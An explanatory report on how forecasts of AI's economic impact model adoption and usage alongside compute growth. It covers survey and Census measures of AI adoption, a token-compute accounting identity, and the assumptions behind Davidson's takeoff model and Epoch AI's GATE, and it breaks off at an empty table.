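# How AI forecasts model adoption and usage alongside compute growth

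## What a forecast must assume about the use of AI

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate what AI systems will be able to do in coming years and how much they will change the economy. Many start from compute, the computing work available to AI, because outsiders can estimate it from chip sales and it has risen together with the abilities of AI systems. The economic effect also depends on use, meaning how many people and firms adopt AI and how much they do with it. Some forecasts model use explicitly, while others assume a fixed delay or a single percentage. A forecast that leaves use out implicitly assumes that use follows ability immediately.

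Compute is easier to track than use. According to *Data Insights*, a series from the research organisation Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. AI use has no comparable measure. A 2026 briefing guide from the think tank Brookings compared surveys from several countries and found no consistent definition of AI adoption.

### From chips to output

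Investment leads to compute, compute to capability, and capability to output through availability, adoption and usage. Each step can grow at its own rate or stall while the one before it keeps growing.

Investment is the money that companies put into chips, data centres and research. It buys compute, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. When Epoch AI published *GATE* (2025), a paper on its economic model of automation, the leading chip for training AI was the Nvidia H100. It cost about $30,000 and could perform around 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3 × 10²² in a year. Better software gets more out of the same chip, so effective compute is physical compute multiplied by a factor for software efficiency. If a company triples its chips while its programmers halve the operations needed for a given result, its effective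 compute grows sixfold. *GATE* cites studies which found that the compute needed to train a model to a fixed benchmark accuracy halves every 9 to 16 months.

Developers use compute for training and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters) until it performs well. Inference runs the model, for customers or for the developer's own staff. The developer can copy a trained model freely, so the compute needed for training doesn't depend on how much the model is used, but every use takes more inference compute. Training and inference overlap in practice, because developers keep training models after release and run existing models to write training data for new ones.

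Capability is what a model can do under test, whether or not anybody uses it for that. Forecasters often reduce it to one figure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) treats a model's expected score on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) as depending on the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty, with a score of 50% when the two are equal. This makes trends easy to draw, but it assumes that a single number captures what models can do. A high capability figure also does not guarantee useful work. Epoch AI's *Publications* page lists a test from November 2026 in which Kelly Hong gave six models real tasks from the organisation's work. None met its standard for employees, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model.

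A capability becomes available when people can use it through a product, at some price and in sufficient quantity. *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan on his work with Sayash Kapoor, uses programming to illustrate the stages from capability to adaptation. Language models are the capability, an AI code editor is the product, and early adoption is individuals making simple apps with AI. People adapt to the technology later still. A shortage of chips can also limit availability. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) notes that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has reduced quotas at peak hours to manage demand.

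Adoption is the share of people, firms or tasks that use AI at all. Usage is how much the adopters use it, in hours, requests or tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Economists call adoption the extensive margin and usage the intensive margin, and they call the spread of a technology through a population over time its diffusion. (*GATE* applies the two margins to tasks: the share of tasks that AI can perform, and the number of "digital workers" performing them. The terms need checking whenever a forecaster moves a number from one literature to another.)

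AI adoption can be widespread even when usage is low. Brookings cites a working paper from February 2026 that surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Around 70% of firms actively used AI, but the executives themselves used it for only about 1.5 hours a week. Their hours are only a rough indication of usage across the firm. Still, a forecaster who looked only at the 70% figure would conclude that diffusion was mostly complete.

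AI raises economic output only where usage improves the way people work. About 90% of the firms in the same survey reported that AI had no effect on their employment or productivity over the previous three years. Trials of particular tools have had mixed results. Customer-support staff became 15% more productive in one field study, while experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks in a trial of tools from early 2025. The slowdown shows that an hour of usage doesn't add a fixed amount of output, though it is poor evidence about current models because those tools are now old.

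### What use pays for, displaces and produces

AI companies use customers' payments to buy chips. Epoch AI reports that rapid growth in revenue and funding allowed OpenAI and Anthropic to expand their compute faster than the world as a whole, and that Anthropic moved to secure more compute in response to demand for its models. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

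However, revenue does not cover all of the spending. Press reports collected by Epoch AI imply that Anthropic had about $9.7 billion in expenses and $4.5 billion in revenue in 2025, so more than half of the money had to come from elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes build-outs that cost far more than the largest developers' current profits. Investors are paying for use that they expect later. Compute can therefore grow faster than use for some years, but a forecast that assumes this must also assume how long investors will wait.

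Serving users also takes chips away from training, at least until more chips arrive. Epoch AI, working from press reports, put OpenAI's 2024 compute spending at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, so inference was about 31% of the total. The reports on Anthropic for 2025 imply $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for inference, or about 40% for inference. These figures are unconfirmed and cover two companies in different years, so they do not establish a trend.

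Only part of the remaining compute goes into the next model. At the three companies that Epoch AI examined, much of the research and development compute went to experiments, and only a small share went to the final training run, which produces the released model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, even though the company's projected research and development compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. (The 2024 figure is somewhat higher than the one given above.) A forecaster who converts total compute directly into the size of the largest training run will miss cases like this.

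Training and inference can also partly replace each other, since a model that works longer on a problem can match one with more training. In an example from *GATE*, a hundredfold increase in inference raises capability as much as a tenfold increase in training, though this substitution stops working beyond a few factors of ten. Some growth in inference compute per request therefore raises capability without adding users.

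Finally, AI has to be used for its capabilities to produce output. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a theoretical study of rapid automation, lists reasons a firm might not hand over a task that AI could technically perform: the costs of verifying results and assuring quality, legal liability, and the work of integrating the system. When firms do hand tasks over and produce more, the economy has more to invest in compute, which completes the feedback loop at the core of Epoch AI's model.

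### The accounting identity

Whatever a forecaster believes about people's behaviour, the quantities over any period have to satisfy two equations:

tokens = users × requests per user × tokens per request

inference compute = tokens × FLOP per token

For a language model, FLOP per token is roughly twice the number of active parameters, because each parameter that the model applies to a token takes one multiplication and one addition. Attention, the mechanism that relates a token to the text before it, adds more operations as the text gets longer. Kimi K2.6, the open model that Epoch AI used for its estimates, has about 32 billion active parameters, so it uses about 64 billion FLOP per token before attention.

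A hypothetical company has one million users, who each send ten 1,000-token requests a day, for a total of 10 billion tokens. If its model has 50 billion active parameters, each token takes about 10¹¹ FLOP, excluding attention, and inference takes 10²¹ FLOP a day. A dozen H100 chips could do that at their theoretical peak. If the company uses the same amount of compute for training, its total is 2 × 10²¹ FLOP a day. If its total compute then grows tenfold while each user still sends ten requests a day, the increase could go to any of the following.

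| Where the increase goes | Users | Tokens per request | FLOP per token | Inference (FLOP a day) | Training (FLOP a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 million | 1,000 | 10¹¹ | 10²¹ | 10²¹ |
| More users | 10 million | 1,000 | 10¹¹ | 10²² | 10²² |
| Longer requests | 1 million | 10,000 | 10¹¹ | 10²² | 10²² |
| A larger model | 1 million | 1,000 | 10¹² | 10²² | 10²² |
| More training | 1 million | 1,000 | 10¹¹ | 10²¹ | 1.9 × 10²² |
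| Fewer users, much longer requests | 500,000 | 20,000 | 10¹¹ | 10²² | 10²² |

Every row after the starting point totals 2 × 10²² FLOP a day, but the number of users ranges from half a million to ten million. A forecaster cannot tell from compute growth alone which row will come true.

Real requests differ by as much as the invented ones. Epoch AI models general usage as requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, and the long requests of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) as 128,000 of input and 1,000 of output. A user who moves from general requests to agent requests uses about 14 times as many tokens per request. Epoch AI also cites a figure that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which is more than 23 million a day for each employee, compared with 10,000 for each user at the table's starting point. A forecast should also count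 usage by developers' own staff. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month.

The terms also affect one another. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that compute costs were falling steeply but usage was rising faster, so total spending kept climbing. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. A forecaster who lowers FLOP per token but holds the number of tokens constant will probably underestimate users' demand for compute.

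The identity counts physical FLOP. Software gains enter it by lowering the FLOP per token needed for answers of a given quality, so a forecaster who puts effective compute on the other side of the equation counts those gains twice. Memory bandwidth also limits how many users can be served, because moving data out of memory usually takes longer than the arithmetic while a model writes its answer. This is one reason to treat inference capacity separately from raw compute. The two have recently grown at different rates. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6 times in a year, and compute capacity 2.6 times.

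### Compute-led and diffusion-led forecasts

A compute-led forecast derives the use of AI mainly from growth in compute and capability. The forecaster projects investment and chips, estimates from compute the share of tasks that AI can perform, and assumes that people use AI where the benefits exceed the costs, as in GATE. This approach is attractive because of its inputs. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, that compute trends follow from hardware economics, that capital investment reflects the informed bets of people with money at stake, and that the relation between compute and model performance has been regular. The forecaster must still assume a relation between compute and useful tasks, and that users respond promptly once AI is worth its price.

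A diffusion-led forecast assumes that the speed of adoption and reorganisation sets the pace of economic effects. The forecaster starts from who uses AI now and how quickly use is spreading, often with an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling, and assumes that capability makes use possible but does not cause it. Current behaviour is observable, which is an advantage, but the forecaster must assume that its pattern will survive large changes in what AI can do. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that assumption. In its model, rapid gains in capability can go with little economic transformation for a time. Firms might even shrink at first, as managers do more with AI agents, until AI passes a threshold in its ability to coordinate work and the economy shifts suddenly towards a giant AI firm. Diffusion-led forecasts therefore need not predict slow or smooth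 change.

Forecasters can combine the approaches. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, for instance, has capability grow exponentially while adoption follows a separate curve. Whichever they choose, they face the same questions, and it helps to take them in this order:

1. How much compute will exist, and who will pay for it before the revenue arrives?
2. How much of it will go to training and research, and how much to inference?
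3. What will the resulting models be able to do, and at what cost per task?
4. When will that capability reach people in a product, and at what price?
5. What share of which population will adopt it, and by when?
6. How many requests will adopters make, how long will the requests be, and how large a model will answer them?
7. Does the compute for all those tokens fit within the inference compute from question 2? If it does not, will prices rise, will models shrink, or will some users go without?
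8. How much output will the usage add, and after what delay?
9. How much of the resulting revenue will go back into compute, and does that change the answer to question 1?

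## Choosing a measure of adoption and usage

A forecast of adoption needs a population, a definition of use and a period, and the published statistics differ on all three. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compared three American surveys from late 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request) for their jobs, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Forecasts that start from 18% and from 78% will mostly differ, even if they make the same assumptions about the technology.

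### Surveys of people

The loosest measure counts everyone who has ever tried a product. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* cites a Pew Research Center finding from June 2025 that 34% of US adults had used ChatGPT. That figure includes anyone who tried it once in 2023, so it can hardly fall, and it leaves out people who use only rival products.

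For current use, a more detailed American series comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, which the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run online every quarter among adults aged 18 to 64. They copy the core questions, timing and structure of the government's monthly labour force survey and check their sample against national employment and earnings figures, as they explain in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. They added questions on generative AI in August 2024. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* counts anyone who uses it at work or elsewhere, while *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* counts only employed people who use it for their jobs. The newest readings are in Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, and the earlier figures for hours are in FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*.

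| | Start of series (2024) | Second quarter of 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI at all | 44.6% | 61.8% | 60.8% |
| Workers who use it for their jobs | 33.3% | 45.2% | 40.5% |
| Share of all work hours spent using it | 4.1% | 6.3% | 5.3% |

Use at work fell by almost five points in a single quarter, while overall use fell by one. The survey reaches roughly 3,500 workers each time, and chance alone would rarely produce a fall that large in a simple random sample of that size. Summer holidays aren't an obvious explanation either, because use at work rose between the second and third quarters of 2025. The cause is unknown, but the August 2026 figure was still about three points higher than a year earlier. A forecaster should wait for more readings before concluding that adoption has peaked.

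The hours series relies on people's memory of how many days they used generative AI in the previous week, and for how long. Bick and colleagues have them answer in ranges, which give a lower and an upper bound on their hours, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours* uses the midpoint. For example, if someone works 40 hours a week and their answers imply between one and three hours of AI use, they are counted as using it for two hours, or 5% of their work hours. People who don't use AI count as zero.

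Dividing the share of hours by the share of workers who use AI gives a rough figure for usage per adopter. It was 12% or 13% of adopters' working time at the start, 14% in the second quarter of 2026 and 13% in August. Most of the growth in AI-assisted hours therefore came from new users, and the average user's hours barely changed. (Their tokens may have grown a great deal, since an hour with an AI agent can consume far more than an hour with a chatbot.)

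Computer records suggest much lower usage. Exame's *Quanto do seu dia já passa por IA?* (2026) reported that ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring employees' computers, had analysed 443 million working hours at 1,111 organisations. Among people who used AI, 57% spent less than 1% of their hours in AI tools. The difference doesn't show how much people exaggerate, because a worker may count the whole afternoon spent on a report that AI helped with, while the software may count only the minutes in the tool. ActivTrak's customers are also not a random sample of employers.

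Other surveys ask how often people use AI. In August 2026, Gallup found that 32% of 21,648 US employees used AI at least a few times a week and 16% used it every day, according to Exame. In February, 28% used it daily or weekly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* (2026). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, worked with Ipsos and Google to survey nearly 70,000 adults in 62 countries. Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026) reported that in most OECD and G20 countries, 60% to 75% of adults used generative AI at least occasionally, but fewer than 10% used it daily for work. Both daily figures can be right because the OECD surveyed adults in many countries, while Gallup surveyed only US employees.

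Frequency doesn't show what people use AI for. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed workers the ten tasks that O*NET, a US government database, lists as most important in their occupation. The workers marked the tasks they perform, and those who use AI at work marked the ones it regularly helps with. Equitable Growth's summary of the results from nearly 14,000 workers, also titled *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), reports that at least 20% of workers had adopted AI in more than 80% of occupations. Fewer than 3% of tasks had adoption above 50% among the people who perform them. Medical secretaries used AI at a rate of 16.8%, compared with the 61% predicted from what AI could do in their jobs. A forecaster who works task by task can start from these adoption rates instead of inferring use from each task's exposure to AI.

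### Surveys of firms

The US Census Bureau has asked businesses about AI every two weeks since September 2023, in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The sample of 1.2 million businesses is divided into groups of 200,000, and each group is surveyed every 12 weeks. In late 2025, about 20,000 businesses replied to each survey, roughly one in ten of those asked. Each business reports whether it used AI in the previous two weeks. Firms that did are counted equally, whether they have three employees or 30,000, and whether one person drafts advertisements with a chatbot or the firm runs its warehouses with AI.

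Small movements in this series can mislead. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, recalls a September 2025 chart by the investment firm Apollo that appeared to show adoption falling from around 14% to 12% at companies with 250 or more employees. That dip did not start a lasting decline. Under a broader survey question, the figure for the same group rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

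Executives report much higher adoption. The 78% in Allen's comparison comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, which surveys senior managers and weights their answers by employment. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), the working paper that Brookings cites, put the share of firms using AI at 69%. The paper's October revision gives 78%, according to *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026), an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа. But the revision's sample has nearly 9,000 executives in seven countries instead of nearly 6,000 in four, so the nine-point difference reflects both growth in adoption and a change in who answered.

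The choice of sample can change the result greatly. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 alumni of its training programme for small businesses and found that 86% used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). The Census figure for AI use among all US employers that month was about 23%. Owners who apply for a training programme are probably more interested in new tools than other owners.

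A survey can also apply a stricter test than whether a firm uses AI. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, McKinsey found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. This figure suits a forecast of agent adoption at very large companies, but not one of adoption across the economy, where most firms are small.

### The breaks in the Census series

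Until autumn 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". The share that said yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, as Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment*. In November 2025, the Bureau began asking about use in "any of its business functions", which added marketing, accounting and administration. The measured share jumped to 17–18%.

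*Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied, lists every reading since the two weeks to 16 November 2025. The readings start at 17.3% and reach 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October. The Census Bureau's own summary, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), gives a range of 17% to 20% for December to May, which agrees with the list.

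A forecaster who joins the two series gets a jump that never happened:

| Data used | First reading | Last reading | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old question only | 3.7% (September 2023) | about 10% (autumn 2025) | just over 60% |
| Broader question only | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (October 2026) | about 50% |
| Both joined | 3.7% (September 2023) | 24.6% (October 2026) | about 85% |

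The joined series grows faster than either of its parts. If the growth rates continued for one more year, the broader question alone would give about 37% of firms in October 2027, and the joined series about 46%. Joining the series distorts growth more over short periods. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the joined series more than doubles, from about 10% to 23.8%, and readers could easily but mistakenly credit the increase to models released that winter.

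Multiplying the old readings by a constant does not solve the problem, because the right multiplier depends on the mix of industries. Among the five large industries that Allen examined, the change of wording raised the measured rate by between 47% (professional services) and 159% (manufacturing). A multiplier based on European data is even less accurate. *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) compared the American data with a European survey that asks about eight AI technologies used for any purpose. In Europe, use for any purpose was about five times as common as use in production. That ratio would predict a rate of 45% for the United States in October 2025, but the new question found 17%. The St. Louis Fed economists suggest that a single general question misses uses that the European list of technologies picks up.

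It is safer to fit the two parts with a separate level for each. In the simplest version,

log(share) = a + b × time + c × new question

where "new question" is 0 before November 2025 and 1 afterwards. The term c absorbs the jump, and b measures growth within the two periods. This assumes that use in production and use in any function grow at the same rate. If they don't, the forecaster should drop the old data and accept a shorter series.

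The wording changed again in October 2026. Following an executive order on official terminology, the Bureau now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this is the new name for AI. The share of firms answering yes showed no obvious jump this time, going from 24.6% to 24.2% and then to 25.0%. But in the first survey with the new wording, the share that did not know whether they used the technology rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, as IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reported, and the share answering no fell from 65.8% to 61.9%. Nobody has established that the new name caused this. Whatever the cause, the rise in "do not know" answers affects the trend. Among firms that answered yes or no, adoption rose from 27.2% to 28.1%, while the headline figure fell.

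The data have two smaller interruptions. The Bureau collected nothing during the government shutdown from 1 October to 13 November 2025, which left a gap between the old question and the broader one. *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6* explains that the Bureau also draws a new sample every year. The reading barely moved when the sample changed in late July 2026, from 21.5% just before to 21.8% just after.

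### How workers and firms can both be right

Suppose that an economy has 99 firms with 10 workers each and one firm with 1,000. Twenty of the small firms use AI, and so does the large one. Half of the workers at these 21 firms use it themselves, for a tenth of their hours. Four accurate surveys would find the following:

- 21% of firms use AI.
- 60% of workers are at a firm that uses AI (1,200 of 1,990).
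- 30% of workers use AI.
- 3% of work hours involve AI.

Employment in the United States is also spread very unevenly across firms. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms but provide 27% of employment, while firms with 250 or more make up less than 1% and provide 56%. The largest firms are also the most likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper by Kathryn Bonney and colleagues, reports that 18% of firms used AI in one set of Census answers from the winter of 2025–26. Weighting each firm by its employment raises the rate to 32%.

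Weighting explains only part of the gap with the 78% that executives reported. Allen suggests that businesses answering the Census may still count only substantial uses of AI, since the Bureau originally worded its question to capture those. Executives may also feel pressure to report adopting AI. Employees sometimes use AI without telling their managers, which would lower the firm figures relative to the worker figures, but Allen doubts that this still explains much when so many executives report adoption.

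Before the Census Bureau broadened its question, surveys found that 35% to 40% of workers used AI but only 5% to 7% of firms did, and several early papers concluded that AI was spreading slowly among firms. The St. Louis Fed economists call this gap mostly illusory. That may be slightly overstated, given how much their European comparison overshot the new American figure, but the bureau's original, narrower question clearly produced a good part of the gap.

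### Counts from AI companies

AI companies have detailed records of how people use their products, and they choose which parts to publish. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025, but no outside source has confirmed the figure. A person with two accounts can be counted twice, and someone who asks one question a week counts the same as someone who uses ChatGPT for work all day.

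Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's internal records to study usage in *How People Use ChatGPT*. They classified messages automatically so that no researcher had to read them. In July 2025, about 700 million weekly users sent 18 billion messages a week, or roughly 26 each. More than 70% of messages were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier. The study covered only consumer plans, not the accounts that companies buy for their staff, so it probably understates the share of messages about work. Its message counts are still useful for estimating requests per user in the accounting identity.

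The Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by O*NET task. In the first edition, from February 2025, software development and writing made up nearly half of usage. These figures are shares of one company's conversations, so if coding grows faster than everything else, the share for teaching can fall even when more teachers use Claude than before. Bick and colleagues point out that researchers usually classify chats without knowing the user's occupation, and tend to assign too many to generic activities that many occupations share.

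Token totals are the measure furthest removed from the number of people using a model. By its own count, Google processed 480 trillion tokens a month in May 2025 and 1.3 quadrillion in October. OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models, publishes totals for each model. Its totals quickly show when its customers switch models, but they exclude everyone who buys directly from a model's developer.

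Longer reasoning inflates token totals, because many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Suppose a user asks a 100-token question and gets a 400-token answer. If a newer model first writes 4,500 tokens of reasoning, the exchange grows from 500 tokens to 5,000, even though the number of users, the number of requests and the length of the answer haven't changed. A forecaster who treats this tenfold increase as adoption will greatly overestimate adoption. Reasoning tokens do belong in a forecast of inference compute, however, because chips have to produce them.

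### Matching the measure to the forecast

| Measure | Collected by | What it misses | Forecast it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who have ever used AI | Pew | Frequency, and people who stopped | How many people a product has reached |
| Workers who use AI | Bick and colleagues, Gallup | Time spent | Diffusion through the workforce |
| Share of firms | US Census Bureau | Firm size and depth of use | Diffusion among businesses |
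| Workers at adopting firms | Atlanta Fed | Whether the workers use it | Upper limit on access at work |
| Share of work hours | Bick and colleagues | How much AI does in an hour | Effects on output |
| Weekly users | OpenAI | Other products, and usage per person | Demand for one product |
| Requests and conversations | OpenAI, Anthropic | Length, and often the user's occupation | Usage per person, and types of use |
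| Tokens | Google, OpenRouter | Number of people, and value to them | Inference compute |

Several rules follow for anyone about to make a forecast:

1. Choose the quantity that the next calculation needs. A forecast of chips needs tokens, and a forecast of output needs hours or tasks.
2. Write the question so that a stranger could score it, with the population, the exact wording, the period and the publication. "US firms using AI in 2027" could resolve at 30% or at 80%.
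3. Decide in advance what happens if the wording changes. The Census Bureau has changed its question twice in a year, so this is a practical concern.
4. Take the starting level and the growth rate from the same series, on the same side of any break.
5. Average the Census readings over six surveys, which covers every group in the sample once.
6. Forecast adoption together with usage per adopter, and use the same population for both. Multiplying workers who use AI by hours per user works. Multiplying firms that use AI by hours per worker does not.

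## Deriving use from growth in compute

Compute-led models estimate future AI use from growth in compute rather than from a count of users, hours or tokens. Tom Davidson set out the method in his 2023 takeoff model, and Epoch AI built a version of it into GATE, its 2025 model of the world economy. Both models leave out the delay between a task becoming worth giving to AI and people handing it over.

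### Davidson's takeoff model

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them, an interval he called "takeoff". He weighted each task by what people earned for doing it in 2020. His framework extended Bio Anchors, an earlier method that uses comparisons with the brain and evolution to estimate the compute needed to train human-level AI.

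Davidson treated takeoff as a distance divided by a speed. The distance is the "effective FLOP gap": how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do every cognitive task than AI that can do 20% of them. His best guess was four orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times, though he thought anything from one to eight orders plausible. The speed is the growth of the largest training run, which has three parts:

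effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Because the parts multiply, their growth rates add. In a simple version of the model, effective compute in the largest run grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly triples. At that rate, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years.

That estimate assumes that developers demonstrate the systems they build but never put them to use. When Davidson modelled human investment in more detail, takeoff lengthened to about 12 years. He then assumed that AI would take over tasks in research and the wider economy as soon as it could do them, which cut takeoff to about five years. In this model, AI speeds up its own development only if people use it, so a forecaster who assumes later use must also expect capabilities to arrive later.

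Davidson ran the model many times with different inputs. The median takeoff lasted about three years, and takeoff lasted between 0.8 and 12.5 years in the middle 80% of runs.

Davidson's definitions include some of the conditions for adoption. AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from adapting their work to it, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. Automating the task also requires enough compute to replace everyone who does it. If people write a billion emails a day, for example, AI has to be able to write more than a billion. But the definition doesn't require organisations to make the change a priority. He estimated that AI able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output if people deployed it wherever it was profitable.

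The full *Takeoff speeds report* separates "capabilities takeoff" from "impact takeoff" and describes its framework as most reliable for capabilities. Its measures of impact leave out various possible delays. In his personal estimates, Davidson made a rough allowance for delays in training and deploying advanced AI, and also allowed for sudden jumps in ability. His median stayed at three years, but his 90th percentile rose from 12.5 years to 20. He made these adjustments by eye and did not measure the delays.

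### How GATE turns investment into digital workers

In Davidson's model, the forecaster sets how quickly investment grows, whereas in GATE investment responds to what AI is expected to earn. A "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker in charge of the world economy, divides output each year between consumption, chips, research and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. The planner tries to maximise people's consumption over time, with future consumption counting for less.

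**From investment to effective compute.** Effective compute changes for three reasons each year:

change in effective compute = software growth × existing effective compute − depreciation × existing effective compute + investment in chips × FLOP per dollar × software efficiency

Software improvements make chips already in use more productive, whereas hardware improvements apply only to new purchases. *GATE* starts with software efficiency growing by 70% a year and chips depreciating by 30%, so effective compute would at first grow at a rate of about 40% a year even if nobody bought another chip. Buying chips faster raises their cost steeply because the industry needs new factories, which take around two years to build.

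**From effective compute to capability.** Whatever compute the planner gives to training adds to the largest training run. Extra inference can then stretch the trained model, as the first section described:

capability = largest training run × (inference multiplier)^(1/m)

By default m is 2 and the multiplier can go up to 100,000. A model that works on a problem for as long as possible can therefore match one with about 316 times as much training.

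**From capability to tasks.** GATE arranges all the tasks that people do for pay in a line from easiest to hardest. It then needs three numbers: the compute at which AI can do every task (T), the gap between that point and the point where automation starts to rise (in orders of magnitude), and the share of tasks already automated at the beginning. Between the two points, with C for capability,

share = initial share + (1 − initial share) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ T + gap) ÷ gap

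Below the lower point, the share stays at its initial level, and above T it stays at 100%. Between the two, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points, so the function is piecewise log-linear.

By default, the initial share is 10%, the rise begins at about 10^30.5 FLOP, and full automation takes 10^36.5 FLOP, so each tenfold increase in compute over that range adds 15 percentage points. The largest training run at the start of the simulation is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the entire rise lies well beyond any model in the calibration data. Epoch AI took the figure for full automation from the Bio Anchors work and allows anything from 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP.

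**From tasks to digital workers.** The share shows which tasks AI can do, but not how much of each it does. For that, GATE counts "digital workers":

digital workers on a task = inference compute given to the task ÷ compute needed to do one person's work

The default requirement ranges from 10¹⁵ FLOP a year for the easiest task to 10²⁴ for the hardest, with a task in the middle needing about 3 × 10¹⁹. An H100 chip running at its peak of about 3 × 10²² FLOP a year could run roughly 1,000 digital workers on the middle task. A single worker on the hardest task would need more than 30 chips.

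Those figures apply only when the largest model has had enough training for the task. If the middle task needs ten times the training compute of the largest run so far, extra inference can make up the difference, but the compute needed per worker rises a hundredfold. The same chip then supplies about ten workers.

**Dividing compute between training and inference.** The cost penalty gives the planner a reason to keep training. Training extends the list of tasks that AI can do and makes the difficult ones cheaper to run, while inference puts more digital workers on today's tasks. The planner looks decades ahead when weighing the two, since a typical simulation covers 80 years. The shares of compute for training and inference have to add up to 100%.

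In GATE, no compute is ever idle, so use always equals capacity. A forecaster who takes the model's digital workers as a prediction of usage is therefore assuming that every chip is in use. The economist Ben Golub touched on this in a review that Epoch AI published. He doubted that an economy accumulates digital workers, because people turn instances of a model on and off as they need them. In his view, it accumulates ideas, software and specialised equipment instead.

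### Where adoption enters

Adoption enters GATE through the initial share and through the planner's comparison of costs and benefits.

Epoch AI inferred the initial share of automated tasks from spending on compute rather than from a survey. It fixed the model's other parameters and looked for the share at which the model's compute spending, as a fraction of world output, matched the real figure. That spending had grown from nothing to about 0.1% of world output by the 2000s, which implied that about 10% of tasks were automated. As a second source, *GATE* cites an estimate by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that automation and related changes altered the task content of production by about 10% between 1987 and 2017.

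This 10% includes decades of ordinary computing, so it isn't comparable with the share of workers who use generative AI or the share of tasks they use it for. The estimate also depends on what the spending is for. If companies build data centres years ahead of demand, a forecaster who repeats the calibration will probably find a higher share of automated tasks, even if AI use hasn't grown.

After the starting point, the planner gives AI every task it can do for which the benefits exceed the costs. Building chip capacity takes time in GATE, but the capacity can be used immediately, with no delay for people to learn how to use AI, persuade a manager, renegotiate a contract or wait for a regulator.

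The paper's limitations section doesn't mention the time customers take to start using a product that is already available, legal and worth its price. It does discuss scarce training data, physical tasks, the time workers need to retrain, and rules that could keep AI out of certain occupations, such as judges and lawyers. It also says that the model cannot show how competition affects AI companies' decisions to release or withhold a capability. Customer delay needs its own parameter, because a legal ban lowers the share of tasks that AI can ever take over, while slow customers only postpone the takeover.

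### What a three-year lag would change

An example with invented numbers shows how much this omission can matter. Suppose that full automation takes 10³⁵ FLOP, the gap is eight orders of magnitude and the initial share is 5%. Automation then starts to rise at 10²⁷ FLOP, and each tenfold increase adds about 11.9 percentage points. At 10³¹ FLOP, halfway through the gap, AI can automate

5% + 95% × 4/8 = 52.5%

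of tasks. Now suppose that effective compute grows tenfold a year and that use trails capability by three years. People are then using AI only for the tasks it could do at 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 5% + 95% × 1/8, or 16.9%.

| Year | Effective compute (FLOP) | Tasks AI can automate | Tasks automated with a three-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
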